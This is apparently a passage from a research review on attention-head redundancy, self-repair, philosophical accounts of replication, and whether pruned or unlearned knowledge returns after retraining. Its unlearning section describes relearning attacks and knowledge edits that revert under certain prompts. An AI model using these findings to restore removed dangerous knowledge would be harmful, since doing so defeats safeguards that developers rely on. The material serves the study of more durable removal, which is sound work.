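Some reported turnover is so fast that it may be partly noise. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) sorted heads by role and found that the sets of heads specialised in particular answers at the last two checkpoints had an overlap of only 0.2. Heads close to the threshold for a role could gain or lose that role without changing much.

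### How alike heads are in separately trained models

If a new head resembles the one it replaces, the old head may have shaped it, or the same training task may have shaped both. Comparing heads across separately trained models shows how much resemblance the task alone can produce, because a head in one model can't influence a head in another.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues trained 26 kinds of small transformer repeatedly, changing only the random starting weights between repeats. They trained each kind with two, four or eight layers 50 times, and each kind the size of GPT-2 small five times. For every head in one model, they looked in the same layer of another model for the head with the most similar attention pattern. A similarity of 1 means the two patterns have the same shape.

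In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Allowing matches from other layers raised the scores only slightly. Training with AdamW, which includes a form of weight decay, made heads in the deeper models more alike across repeats and barely changed how well the models predicted text.

These scores measure where heads attend, not what information they move. Good matches are also easier to find in the early and late layers, because heads there resemble their neighbours within the same model. Heads in the middle layers are more distinctive and are the hardest to match in another model.

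The residual stream was more alike across repeats than the heads were. The numbers aren't directly comparable because Bali and colleagues used a different measure for the stream, but the result suggests that models can reach similar intermediate states with different heads.

Simple types of attention head also recur with some regularity. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) looked for heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models trained from different random initializations. In larger models, these heads appeared earlier in training, and their attention to the previous token rose more steeply and peaked higher.

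Tigges and colleagues likewise found that name movers emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes. The same data and loss can therefore produce the same kind of head at about the same time in separately trained models. So a resemblance between two heads in one model is weak evidence that one came from the other.

### A test for copying

Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, gives a definition that separates copying from mere resemblance. One thing is a replicate of another if the two are similar in some relevant respect and the original helped produce the replicate in a way that is responsible for the similarity.

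A photocopied page meets this definition, even though a separate machine makes the copy. If the original had contained a different word, the copy would too. Two thermometers in the same room also agree, but warming one with your hand doesn't change the other's reading. They agree because their readings have a common cause, the temperature of the room.

The definition suggests a simple test for attention heads. If the first head had worked differently, would the second have differed in the same way? The difference has to match because heads trained together can influence each other without copying.

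Suppose the right name needs a score of 2, and two heads contribute a₁ and a₂. Let the error be:

error = ½(2 − a₁ − a₂)²

Training changes a₂ in proportion to the shortfall, 2 − a₁ − a₂, and stops when the shortfall is zero. Now hold head 1 at different values and let head 2 learn:

| Contribution of head 1 | Head 2 if it copies head 1 | Head 2 if head 1 has no influence on it | Head 2 if it learns from the shared error |
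|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Researchers who see only the middle row find two identical heads and can't tell which explanation is right without changing head 1. With a shared error, head 2 does depend on head 1, but in the opposite direction. If head 1 promoted the wrong name with a strength of 1, head 2 would learn to promote the right one with a strength of 3.

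Language models use a different formula for the error, but their training signal also shrinks as the right word becomes more probable. So a head that does a job should usually make a second head that could do the same job less necessary.

### What accounts of heredity require

Richard Lewontin's 1970 conditions for natural selection are the least demanding. As Godfrey-Smith explains them, individuals must vary, the variation must affect how much they reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble random members of the population. Any mechanism can produce the resemblance. But to apply these conditions, we must already be able to tell which individuals are the parents, and this is difficult with attention heads.

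Richard Dawkins defined a replicator as anything of which copies are made, and David Hull defined a replicator as an entity that passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications. Hull distinguished replicators from interactors, the entities whose interactions with their environment cause some replicators to spread more than others. In a typical animal population, genes are the replicators and whole organisms are the interactors.

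James Griesemer requires material overlap, meaning that part of the parent must become part of the offspring, as when a cell divides. Godfrey-Smith objects that this excludes retroviruses. Their RNA is copied into DNA and then back into RNA, so the new strand contains no part of the old one, yet retroviruses clearly evolve.

Godfrey-Smith's own definition allows replication without material overlap, but it doesn't count everything that recurs. Human thumbs, for example, appear in every generation but aren't replicators. A parent's thumbs contribute a little to the child's existence, but they aren't responsible for the shape of the child's thumbs.

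The copying can also be indirect. A young bird hears an adult's song, stores it in its brain and later sings it. The song alternates between sound waves and neural structures, and a change in either can reach the next bird. Godfrey-Smith considers such songs good candidates for replicators, though less clear ones than genes.

Distillation, in which engineers train one network to reproduce another's outputs, is a comparable case. If the first network had answered differently, the second would have learned those answers instead. A function can therefore pass from one network to another even when no head in the second resembles the head that performed it in the first. Ordinary training lacks this link because its targets come from text, not from an earlier head's output.

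### The case that persistence is enough

Some philosophers deny that selection needs parents and offspring. Papale (2020) reviews several of their arguments in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*.

Frédéric Bouchard's main example is the quaking aspen. A single aspen can look like a forest because it has many trunks growing from one root system, and the largest is thought to cover over 100 acres. Such a grove can succeed for thousands of years by growing and surviving, without producing separate offspring. Bouchard concludes that evolutionary success consists in persistence, and that reproduction is one way to persist.

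Pierrick Bourrat considers populations of "survivors", which never reproduce but differ in how long they last. The more durable ones make up a growing share of the population. Bourrat also proposes temporal heritability, which measures how well a trait persists in a population, whether because its bearers survive or because they reproduce faithfully.

Mathieu Charbonneau goes further and separates inheritance from individual parents. In a thought experiment, a machine makes bacteria, records which kinds do well and uses the records to make the next generation. No bacterium produces another, but the population as a whole retains the effects of past selection, which Charbonneau calls memory.

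The version that best fits attention heads is in Doolittle and Booth's *It's the song, not the singer* (2016). Animals and plants often acquire their microbes from the environment instead of from their parents, and the microbial species vary more from host to host than the functions they perform. Doolittle and Booth therefore propose that the unit of selection is the pattern of interactions (the song), not the species that carry it out (the singers).

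They give the song a causal role. Microbes evolved that could perform the pattern's steps because the pattern already existed, and these microbes rebuild it when conditions are right. Patterns differ in how easily this happens, so some persist and spread better than others. *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants* calls this recruitment of performers the crux of the theory. Without the existing pattern, the performers would have died out or become fundamentally different.

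Recruitment is a weaker condition than copying because it requires only that the new performers would not exist without the pattern. Copying requires that if the replaced performer had been different, the new one would have differed to match.

### Objections to selection by persistence

Papale accepts that selection can work without reproduction but thinks Bouchard's example of an aspen grove fails to show it. Trunks in the grove produce more trunks, and variation among them can spread, so the grove grows by reproduction of its parts. Populations that don't reproduce tend to die out before they can accumulate many useful changes. Papale argues that, to produce adaptations, a population normally also needs some way to replace its losses.

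Papale also objects that switching from organisms to processes doesn't solve the original problem, because critics can still ask why the smaller processes inside cells don't explain the larger one.

Evidence from the history of life is mixed. *The emergence of metabolisms through Earth history and implications for biospheric evolution* finds that nitrogen fixation partly fits the song theory, because its genes seem to have arisen in different lineages and come together later. But methane production and oxygen-releasing photosynthesis have mostly stayed in the same lineages, so for these functions the lineages seem to matter a great deal.

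*Persistence of functional microbiota composition across generations* reports that the predicted functions of microbial communities recur from one generation to the next. This supports one part of the theory, but similar functions might also reappear because each generation of hosts offers microbes the same food and living conditions, even if the earlier community had no influence on the later one.

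Hermida and Okasha (2025) raise the most general objection in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*. They examine a version of the theory that treats all life on Earth as a single persisting unit. They accept that selection can act through survival alone, but only within a population whose members differ. They add that without reproduction, selection at the higher level can explain why a trait remains or becomes more common, but not how it arose.

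An example from the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates why a Darwinian explanation needs a population. Suppose every child in a class is good at music. Each child may have had years of lessons, or the school may have admitted only children who passed a music exam. Only the exam gives a Darwinian explanation, because it explains why the class contains these children and not others, while lessons explain how each child changed.

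### A backup that was already there

Backup name movers in GPT-2 small fail the test for copying their function from the name movers. Ablating the name movers doesn't change the backup heads' weights, and the backup heads become more active when the name movers contribute less, whereas copying would make them less active.

The name movers could still have influenced the backups during training. Because they share an error, the name movers are more likely to have made the backups differ from them than resemble them, but no experiment seems to have altered the name movers during training and then examined the backups. The induction heads that Singh and colleagues studied show that a head can learn its function with no other head to copy, at least in a simple network.

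The song theory might still apply if the rest of the circuit had shaped how the backups developed. In the trained model, the backups do depend on the earlier heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, but that doesn't show they would have developed differently without those heads.

### A role that passes from one head to another

The change from successor head 5.9 to 11.0 looks more like inheritance because one head declines as the other grows. Several processes could produce this pattern:

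- Head 5.9 weakens for an unrelated reason, the error grows, and training strengthens 11.0.
- Head 11.0 becomes better at the task, so training no longer maintains 5.9.
- Head 11.0 could already do the job and contributes more as soon as 5.9 weakens, like a backup after an ablation.

Head 11.0 does not get its mechanism from head 5.9 in any of these cases. Tigges and colleagues find it plausible that self-repair helps keep performance stable, but they didn't test this. They also point out that fewer successor heads might be handling more of the task, in which case a head that loses its role would not always need to be replaced.

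An attention head can read only the output of earlier layers. Head 13.7 in Pythia-1B therefore can't read what 15.7 writes, and heads 7.2, 7.4 and 7.5, which are in the same layer, can't read one another's output. In these cases, the old head could have influenced its replacement only through training.

Something like inheritance could happen through training. In the Pythia circuit, earlier heads pass information to the name movers about which name to avoid and where it is. Suppose the first name mover had used only the position. Training might then have shaped the earlier heads to supply positions, and a new name mover reading the same residual stream might also have learned to use them. The second name mover would then resemble the first partly because of how the first had worked.

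This is close to what Doolittle and Booth describe, because the surviving part of the circuit creates the conditions for a new performer. It could also satisfy Godfrey-Smith, who allows indirect copying. But he adds that when many factors shape the new structure, crediting any one predecessor with the resemblance becomes less accurate.

Researchers could test this by restarting training from a checkpoint before a role changes hands:

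1. Make two copies of the model and force the current name mover to use only the name in one copy and only its position in the other.
2. Continue training both copies on the same data in the same order.
3. Remove the name mover and continue training until another head takes over.
4. Check which kind of information the new head uses.

If the two new heads differed from each other in the same way as the old ones, they would have inherited some of the old heads' features. If both new heads worked alike, a common cause would be the better explanation. The experiment would need several repeats, because small differences early in training can change which head takes over.

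### Weights that engineers copy

When engineers copy a layer's weights into a new layer, the new layer's heads clearly pass the test. If an original weight had been different, its copy would have been different in the same way. Later training can make the two layers diverge, but any remaining similarity that comes from the starting weights is inherited.

A head can still inherit its weights from another head but develop much of its function afterwards. In the model grown to 36 layers, for example, two strong induction heads descended from weak ones.

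The accounts give these answers to whether one head has inherited from another:

| Account | Backup already present | Role moves during training | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewontin | No identifiable parent | No identifiable parent | Yes, if copies count as offspring |
| Dawkins and Hull | No | No evidence of copying | Yes |
| Griesemer | No | No | No, because no material passes on |
| Godfrey-Smith | No evidence of copying | Possible by an indirect route, but untested | Yes |
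| Bouchard and Bourrat | The function persists without needing inheritance | The function persists without needing inheritance | The function can persist by copying as well |
| Doolittle and Booth | Only if the circuit recruited the backup | Only if the circuit recruited the new head | Possible, but copying isn't required |

Griesemer's answer for copied weights is the least informative, since it would be the same for any copied computer file. Godfrey-Smith's account seems the most useful for heads because its answer depends on an experiment researchers could run.

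### Could a persisting function be a unit of selection?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) distinguishes four research questions that people often confuse when they use the phrase "unit of selection". The two that matter most here are whether a function is a replicator and whether it is an interactor whose success affects what spreads.

On present evidence, name moving in an ordinary model is not a replicator, because nobody has shown that one head that does it influences how the next one does. On the persistence view it doesn't have to be a replicator, but there must still be a population of functions that differ in how well they persist.

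That population is hard to find in a single network. Different ways of solving the same task, such as identifying a name by its position or by the name itself, could count as competitors, but Tigges and colleagues found name movers that use both kinds of information. Their Pythia-160M circuit also lacked the duplicate-token heads that the larger models used. It is unclear whether these are variants of one function or different functions. Hermida and Okasha raise the same difficulty about natural cycles of elements such as nitrogen.

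Treating the heads as the population doesn't help much. Ordinary training neither removes nor copies heads, although it changes their roles. An induction head that works well also reduces the error that would have led other heads to learn induction, so its success doesn't obviously make induction heads more common.

Ordinary training changes one network step by step, and the loss explains why a useful function remains. Describing this as selection among functions adds little to the explanation. That description would add more if researchers found several versions of a function in a network and showed that some lasted longer because they were easier for new heads to take up.

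Copied weights are replicators, but copying alone isn't selection. The engineers who enlarged models by copying layers chose the layers by their position, not by how well their heads performed. If they had repeatedly copied the most useful layers and discarded the others, the layers would have met all of Lewontin's conditions.

Selection can also act on whole networks. If engineers train many networks and keep those that handle names best, name moving is a trait that helps a network survive, and each network is an interactor. If the engineers then copy the best network's weights, those weights are replicators. If they instead train a new network from scratch, they pass on only the data and the training code. Changing either would change the new network correspondingly, so the data and code pass the test for copying even when none of the heads do.

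## What returns when a pruned or unlearned model is trained again

An ablation lasts for one run, but engineers who want to remove a behaviour permanently can prune weights, neurons or heads from the model. They can also use unlearning, which changes the weights so that the model loses a chosen piece of knowledge or ability. With either method, further training may bring back what the model lost.

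### Three explanations for a return

| Explanation | What happened | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate compensation | Other components responded to the loss | Much of the behaviour survives the removal itself, before any further training |
| Hidden knowledge | The model stopped using the knowledge but still stores it | The behaviour disappears, then returns with a different prompt, or with training that doesn't produce it in a model that never had it |
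| Relearning | New training supplied the knowledge again | The behaviour returns only when the training data teach it, about as slowly as in a model that never had it |

The most important comparison is with a model that never had the knowledge. Researchers usually make one by training a second model from scratch on the same data, without the material the first model is meant to forget.

Hidden knowledge can return without any training. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Jiakuan Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) replaced facts stored in language models, such as who holds an office. The edited models gave the new answer to a plain question. But when the prompt began with a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters went back to that answer in 70% and 73% of test cases, for two editing methods that did well on standard tests. The usual rate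 is probably lower, because the researchers selected cases that showed the problem. The summary also mentions the old answer, so the model may have copied some of its answers from the prompt.

Fast relearning is another sign that a model has kept some trace of what it lost. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) compared associations that a model had learned and lost with others it had seen equally often but never learned. The model learned the lost ones faster. Practice with the question could have caused this, so the study also made the comparison with questions for which the model had learned a wrong answer. The advantage there was 0.171 in natural-log units, against 0.177 in the first comparison, so most of it came from having once learned the right answer.

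Slow relearning is harder to interpret. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained a network on an artificial grammar, then trained it further without some of the rules. The longer this further training lasted, the longer the network took to relearn the missing rules. At the lowest level of the grammar, it took longer than a network starting from random weights, because training first had to undo the suppression of those rules. Slow relearning therefore doesn't show that a model no longer stores something, since the model may have learned to avoid it.

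### Facts that disappear and return by themselves

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) give the clearest case of hidden knowledge in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a transformer on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B, and then only on biographies of new people whose answers overlapped with B's. Recall of the facts about A collapsed, partly recovered while the model was still training only on the new people, and later declined slowly. The new biographies could not have taught the model about A, so the facts must have survived the collapse.

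One proposed explanation uses a simplified model of memory. Learning the new facts pushes all the model's internal vectors in one shared direction, towards the new answers. Normalisation keeps each vector's length fixed, so a larger shared part leaves less room for the part that identifies a particular fact. If the fact-specific part has length 1 and the shared shift, at right angles to it, has length 3, the whole vector has length √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16. Scaling it back to length 1 shrinks the fact-specific part to about 0.32, so the model gives the new answers.

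At first, the shift also helps with the new people, because it masks the model's specific guesses about them, which are wrong. Once the model has learned the right answers, the shift masks those too, so training reverses it and the old facts become readable again. The later decline is a real loss, caused by the accumulation of small changes to individual facts.

When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift from the transformer's vectors, the collapse disappeared. In a language model pretrained on ordinary text, removing a single direction from each weight update also restored old facts. An engineer who tested the model only during the collapse would have wrongly concluded that the old facts were lost.

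### Concepts that move to other neurons

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, gave an early demonstration of recovery after pruning. They trained three small language models further (fine-tuned them) to label the names of people, places and organisations in a text. They then ranked all the neurons by how differently they responded to place names and other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and trained the models again on the same task.

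The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its labels that are right. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
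| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of the ability and regained nearly all of it in two epochs of retraining. Immediate compensation can't explain the recovery, since the score stayed close to zero until retraining began. But the models were trained on the same task again, and they had originally needed only three epochs to learn it. Without a control model that had never learned the task, the quick recovery doesn't show that any knowledge of place names had survived.

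The DistilGPT2 results are weaker still. Pruning the neurons ranked as important did much less damage than pruning random ones, so the ranking probably missed much of what this model relied on.

Lo and colleagues also looked at where the concept reappeared. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons that respond most to place names fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. Many of the neurons that took over had already responded to related words. One responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" before pruning, to "Maltese" and "Damascus" after two epochs of retraining, and to "Maltese", "Bronze" and "Egyptian" by the eighth.

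The researchers suggest that such neurons were primed for the new role, but warn that the link is weak. In DistilGPT2, most neurons kept responding to similar words whether or not they had taken up place names. The move to earlier layers may come partly from the measure, which ranks neurons against each other, so deleting the top-ranked ones automatically moves others up. Random pruning didn't produce the same move, but it doesn't target the top-ranked neurons, so the comparison can't rule out this effect.

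### A damaged name circuit

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. After three epochs, the logit difference had risen from about 3.6 to 11.6. The existing heads performed the same functions more strongly, including the negative name movers, which lower the right answer's logit. Backup head 10.10 became a name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

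Self-repair also grew during fine-tuning. The researchers ablated name mover 9.9 at different stages and measured self-repair with Rushing and Nanda's formula. The amount rose roughly linearly at first, then changed abruptly. They suggest that dropout and a growing number of backups were responsible, but they didn't test either explanation. The formula measures self-repair in logits, and all the logits involved were growing, so the restored share of the loss may have changed much less.

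In a second experiment, the researchers damaged the circuit with misleading training data instead of deleting heads. One dataset replaced the right name at the end of each sentence with an unrelated name. Another replaced it with the repeated name, and after five epochs of training on that dataset the logit difference was −11.06. When they then trained the models on correct sentences, the ability came back within a few epochs, along with a circuit much like the original. Head 9.9 copied the right name again, and the circuit included some new heads.

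In Chhabra and colleagues' experiment, the old mechanism seems to have returned with retraining, but it may have been only partly lost. After three epochs of training with unrelated names, the damaged model still gave "Mary" a slightly higher logit than "Elizabeth" in an example sentence (21.70 against 21.40). The experiment didn't measure how fast a model without the circuit would learn the task, so it can't distinguish hidden knowledge from relearning.

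### How fast unlearned knowledge comes back

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used several unlearning methods to try to remove what image classifiers had learned from some unusual pictures of aeroplanes. This lowered accuracy on those pictures to about 50%, but further training on the other pictures alone brought it back to nearly 100%. A model trained from scratch without the unusual pictures stayed at 50% after the same further training, so the unlearned models must have retained some information about those pictures.

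With typical pictures, the unlearned models behaved much like the one trained from scratch, presumably because a model can recognise an ordinary aeroplane without having seen that particular picture.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a similar test that Deeb and Roger proposed for language models in 2024. After a model has unlearned a set of facts, testers train it again on some of them and ask it about the rest. If the facts are unrelated, this training can't teach the model the rest, so any that return were still in the model after unlearning. The recovery rate exceeded 88% for leading unlearning methods.

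The text used for retraining affects whether a test can detect information left in an unlearned model. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), retraining on sentences of the same form about other people brought unlearned information back, but retraining on text about the same people in a different format did not. A model could therefore pass a test that retrains it on related topics and still store the information.

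Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how long removal lasts when the training data do contain the missing subject. They trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to exclude or remove biology. They then trained each one on a mixture that was half biology, until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model:

| How biology was kept out | Training steps to catch up | Biology tokens needed |
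|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (a method called RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| No biology articles in the training data | 325 | 85 million |
| No articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science | 350 | 92 million |
| Gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The unlearned model caught up about seven times as fast as models trained on little biology, so most of what it needed was probably still in its weights.

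Gradient masking did as well as the strictest filter. It reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. Training on text labelled as biology can change only the reserved parts. For some of the other text, the model runs with those parts switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, engineers set the reserved parts to zero.

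This gives the rest of the network little chance to develop a backup. In a smaller experiment on removing Spanish, even unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved parts, so 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens taught the remaining parts only as much as 965,000 would have taught an ordinary model.

Gradient masking has to be part of the original training, so it can't help with a model that already exists. It adds about 5% to the computation used in training. Shilov and colleagues tested only small models, and measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out dangerous tasks.

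### Why some edits last longer

For existing models, Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearning resisted further training better when it had moved the weights farther from their original values. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) objects that a random change can also move the weights a long way and ruin the model. It argues that unlearning should change the weights that matter for the unwanted knowledge and spare those that matter for everything else.

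In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) explain why further training can restore a deleted fact. They studied knowledge-graph embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. These systems store each person, place or thing as a vector and use the vectors to score possible facts. To remove one fact about a person, an unlearning method moves that person's vector, which also makes the system worse at true facts about the same person. Further training on true facts moves the vector back, which also restores the deleted fact.

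Facts in such a graph help to predict one another, so even a model trained without the deleted facts will recover some of them. The researchers therefore count only the excess:

leakage = rise in the unlearned model − rise in the model trained without the facts

If the score for the deleted facts rises from 0.10 to 0.30 in the unlearned model and from 0.08 to 0.13 in the comparison model, the leakage is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. One existing method looked nearly as good as retraining immediately after unlearning, but then leaked about as much as it had removed.

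In a simplified version of their mathematics, each direction in which an edit moves the vectors survives further training to a different degree:

surviving share = σ / (λ + σ)

Here λ measures how strongly the direction affects the facts in the new training data, and σ shrinks as training continues. When σ = 1, a direction with λ = 9 keeps 10% of the edit, one with λ = 0.25 keeps 80%, and one with λ = 0 keeps all of it. An edit therefore lasts if it lies in directions that have little effect on those facts.

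Fazel and colleagues built a method that predicts this reversal and chooses its edits accordingly. It reduced leakage by 46–82% compared with the best earlier method for such graphs. *RepSelect* (2026) similarly argues that simple unlearning in language models mostly changes the directions in which a model's internal vectors vary most, which harms its general abilities and makes the edit easy to reverse.

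These newer methods haven't been compared with gradient masking or filtering on the same models. On present evidence, keeping the knowledge out of most of the weights from the start is the safest choice, and later edits vary widely in how well they withstand retraining.

### Yeast that recovers from losing a gene

Biologists have run a comparable experiment by deleting a gene and letting the organism evolve. Szamecz, Boross and colleagues (2014), in *The Genomic Landscape of Compensatory Evolution*, started with 187 yeast strains, each of which grew slowly because it lacked one gene. They grew four separate populations of each strain for about 400 generations. Growth improved by 23% on average, compared with 5% in unmodified yeast grown the same way. In 68% of the strains, at least one population improved clearly more than general adaptation would explain.

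Duplicate genes contributed surprisingly little to recovery. Strains whose missing gene had a duplicate were no more likely to recover than the others. The researchers sequenced the genomes of 41 recovered populations and found only one clear case of compensation through a duplicate. In that case, yeast without *RPL6B* had gained extra copies of a stretch of chromosome that carries its nearly identical duplicate, *RPL6A*. Directly adding copies of *RPL6A* also helped this strain, but not normal yeast.

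Most populations had recovered in some other way. Pairs of populations that had lost the same gene shared, on average, only 5.3% of their mutated genes, though the mutations tended to be in genes with related functions. The cells also did not return to their earlier state. In the eight strains the researchers examined, typically only 10–30% of the genes whose expression had changed after the deletion moved back towards normal.

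It is less certain which mutations caused the recovery. *The Adaptive Landscape of Genetic Interaction Network Has No Impact on Yeast*, a 2021 reanalysis, looked at mutations that had probably disabled further genes in evolved strains. According to a large map of interactions between yeast genes, most of these mutations should have made no difference to growth, and very few should have helped. This casts doubt on the idea that losing a second gene is a common way to recover, but not on the recovery itself.

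Losing more genes can help in at least one case, though. Yeast cells that lack the protein Bem1 can barely establish the polarity they need to grow, but they recover almost completely if they also lose Bem3 and Nrp1. Kingma, Glazenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Global genetic rewiring during compensatory evolution in the yeast polarity network*, disrupted genes throughout the genomes of the recovered strain and normal yeast. Disrupting any of 883 genes, more than 13% of the total, harmed the two strains to different degrees. About half of these genes were more important in the recovered strain and half were less important, and many had no known connection with polarity. Cells that grow almost equally well can depend on rather different genes.

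### The old mechanism or a new one

Yeast that has lost a gene usually recovers through a new mechanism. A few mutations can't rebuild the deleted gene, and natural selection favors any change that speeds up growth, whether or not it restores what the gene did.

Networks give more varied results, which depend largely on what survives the damage. Training on misleading sentences changed what the name mover heads did without removing them, and training on correct sentences turned them back into name movers. Pruning removed the neurons, so others had to take over. Lo and colleagues found where the concept reappeared, but not whether the new neurons process it in the same way. Unlearned knowledge returns quickly, which suggests that retraining mostly reverses the edit and restores the old mechanism, though few of these studies examined the model's internals to check.

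Testing a recovered system in new conditions can help show whether it has regained its old solution or found a new one. Szamecz and colleagues grew 237 of their evolved populations in 14 other environments. Populations that had lost the same gene differed more from each other there than in the environment where they had evolved, and in 8% of cases they grew worse than before they had evolved. Similarly, a retrained model that does well on the retraining task but fails on sentences the original could handle would have found a new solution, although equal performance wouldn't prove that the old one had returned.

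It also matters whether engineers want to remove a fact or a skill. An arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's date of birth, can't be worked out from unrelated text, so if it comes back after training on such text, the model must have kept it. A skill like copying the right name is useful in almost any text, and a model can learn it again even if nothing of the old circuit is left. Removing a fact completely can be enough to keep it from returning, but with a skill, engineers would also have to control what the model learns afterwards.

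## Finding and removing backups along with the original

Engineers who want to delete a behaviour usually start by finding the circuit behind it. Most search methods switch off one component or connection at a time in the intact model and keep those whose loss changes the output, so they can miss backups.

### Why one removal at a time misses a backup

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain the problem with three kinds of logic gate. Suppose two components feed a third. In an AND gate, the third component works only if both inputs are present. In an OR gate, either input is enough. In an additive gate, each input contributes its own share. If each gate's full output is 1, or 2 for the additive gate, single changes have these effects:

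| Gate | Removing one input from the intact model | Restoring one input when both are missing |
|---|---|---|
| AND | −1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | +1 |
| Additive | −1 | +1 |

Removing either input of the OR gate alone doesn't change its output, so a search that tests each input separately will discard both. If the search instead leaves discarded inputs switched off as it continues, it will discard the first input it tests and keep the second, which becomes essential once the first is gone. Two runs that test the inputs in different orders can therefore return different circuits.

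To detect an OR gate, researchers run the model on an altered text that doesn't produce the behaviour, then restore the original outputs one at a time. Restoration misses AND gates, so Chen and colleagues also use removal. They classify a connection as part of an AND gate if only removal detects it, as part of an OR gate if only restoration does, and as additive if both do.

They tested this on GPT-2 small with three tasks, including the Mary-and-John task. Deleting a circuit found with both methods did more damage than deleting one with the same number of connections found by removal alone. The gap was largest for a gradient-based search, which they expect to miss both inputs of an OR gate.

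The smallest circuit that explains a behaviour is therefore the wrong list of parts to delete. It needs every input of each AND gate but only one input of each OR gate. An engineer who wants to remove the behaviour has to cut all the inputs of each OR gate, but can disable an AND gate by cutting just one. Additive inputs belong on both lists. In the name circuit, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while the AND gates joined heads with different functions, so cutting one indispensable function may be easier than finding every head that can copy a name.

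Restoration can still miss a dormant backup, because a real backup head changes its output when the primary heads are removed. Restoring the intact output of head 10.6, for example, would restore little. Researchers have to remove the name movers first to see its larger contribution.

### Searching again after the removal

The method that Gong and colleagues call conditional co-ablation does this in four steps:

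1. Choose the heads already known to perform the function. These are the primary set.
2. In the intact model, ablate each remaining head alone and measure how much the output changes.
3. Ablate the primary set, then ablate each remaining head in addition, and measure the further change.
4. Subtract the first change from the second and rank the heads by the difference.

The size of a change is the variance of the changes in all the logits, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Suppose there are only two possible names, each with probability one half. If ablating a head lowers one name's logit by 0.2, the variance is 0.01. If the same ablation lowers it by 0.6 once the primary set is gone, the variance is 0.09, and the head's score is the difference, 0.08. A head that lowers the logit by 2 in both cases has a variance of 1 each time, so its score is zero. The subtraction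 therefore removes heads that are important but don't become more important when the primary set is gone.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the three name movers and eight known backups in GPT-2 small. They measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is chance:

| How the heads are ranked | Probability |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
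| Best of the four intact-model scores tested as main baselines | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

They also checked whether any similar damage would expose the same heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the output change. With these as the primary set, the result fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

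A score of 0.941 is less impressive for choosing which heads to delete, because only 8 of the 141 candidates are known backups. The top eight heads included four of them, and the top twenty included about six. A variant that uses the ratio of the two effects instead of their difference put all eight in the top twenty.

Two other rankings of heads in the intact model identified the backups better than the 0.665 result. Ranking heads by how closely the strength of their output follows that of the name movers reached 0.93, and ranking them by their attention to the right name reached 0.96. These backups are already partly active, so they leave traces that a completely dormant backup might not. Both rankings also require some prior knowledge of the name movers.

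### From a ranking to a removal

After Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and the top eight heads, the model still got 78% of the sentences right. When they instead removed the name movers and the eight heads ranked highest by the best intact-model baseline, it got only 18% right, although none of those eight was a known backup. That baseline tends to favour earlier layers, so it may have selected heads that supply information to both the name movers and the backups. The second removal also changed the model's predictions on unrelated text more than three times as much as the first. An engineer may therefore have to choose between finding every backup and removing earlier heads that other tasks also need.

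The evidence from other functions is weaker. Gong and colleagues removed four kinds of head from GPT-2 small, including induction heads, and measured how much repair each remaining head contributed, again by holding that head at its output from the intact model. The contributions correlated positively with the method's scores in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

Conditional co-ablation also selected additional heads in eight other models, and ablating them did more damage than ablating random ones. But in three of those models, ablating each head individually in the intact model selected a more damaging set. Averaged over model families, the best intact-model score also did slightly better than conditional co-ablation. These models have no list of known backups, and the most damaging heads need not be backups, so the comparison doesn't show which method finds backups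 best. Conditional co-ablation has so far shown a clear advantage in only one well-studied circuit.

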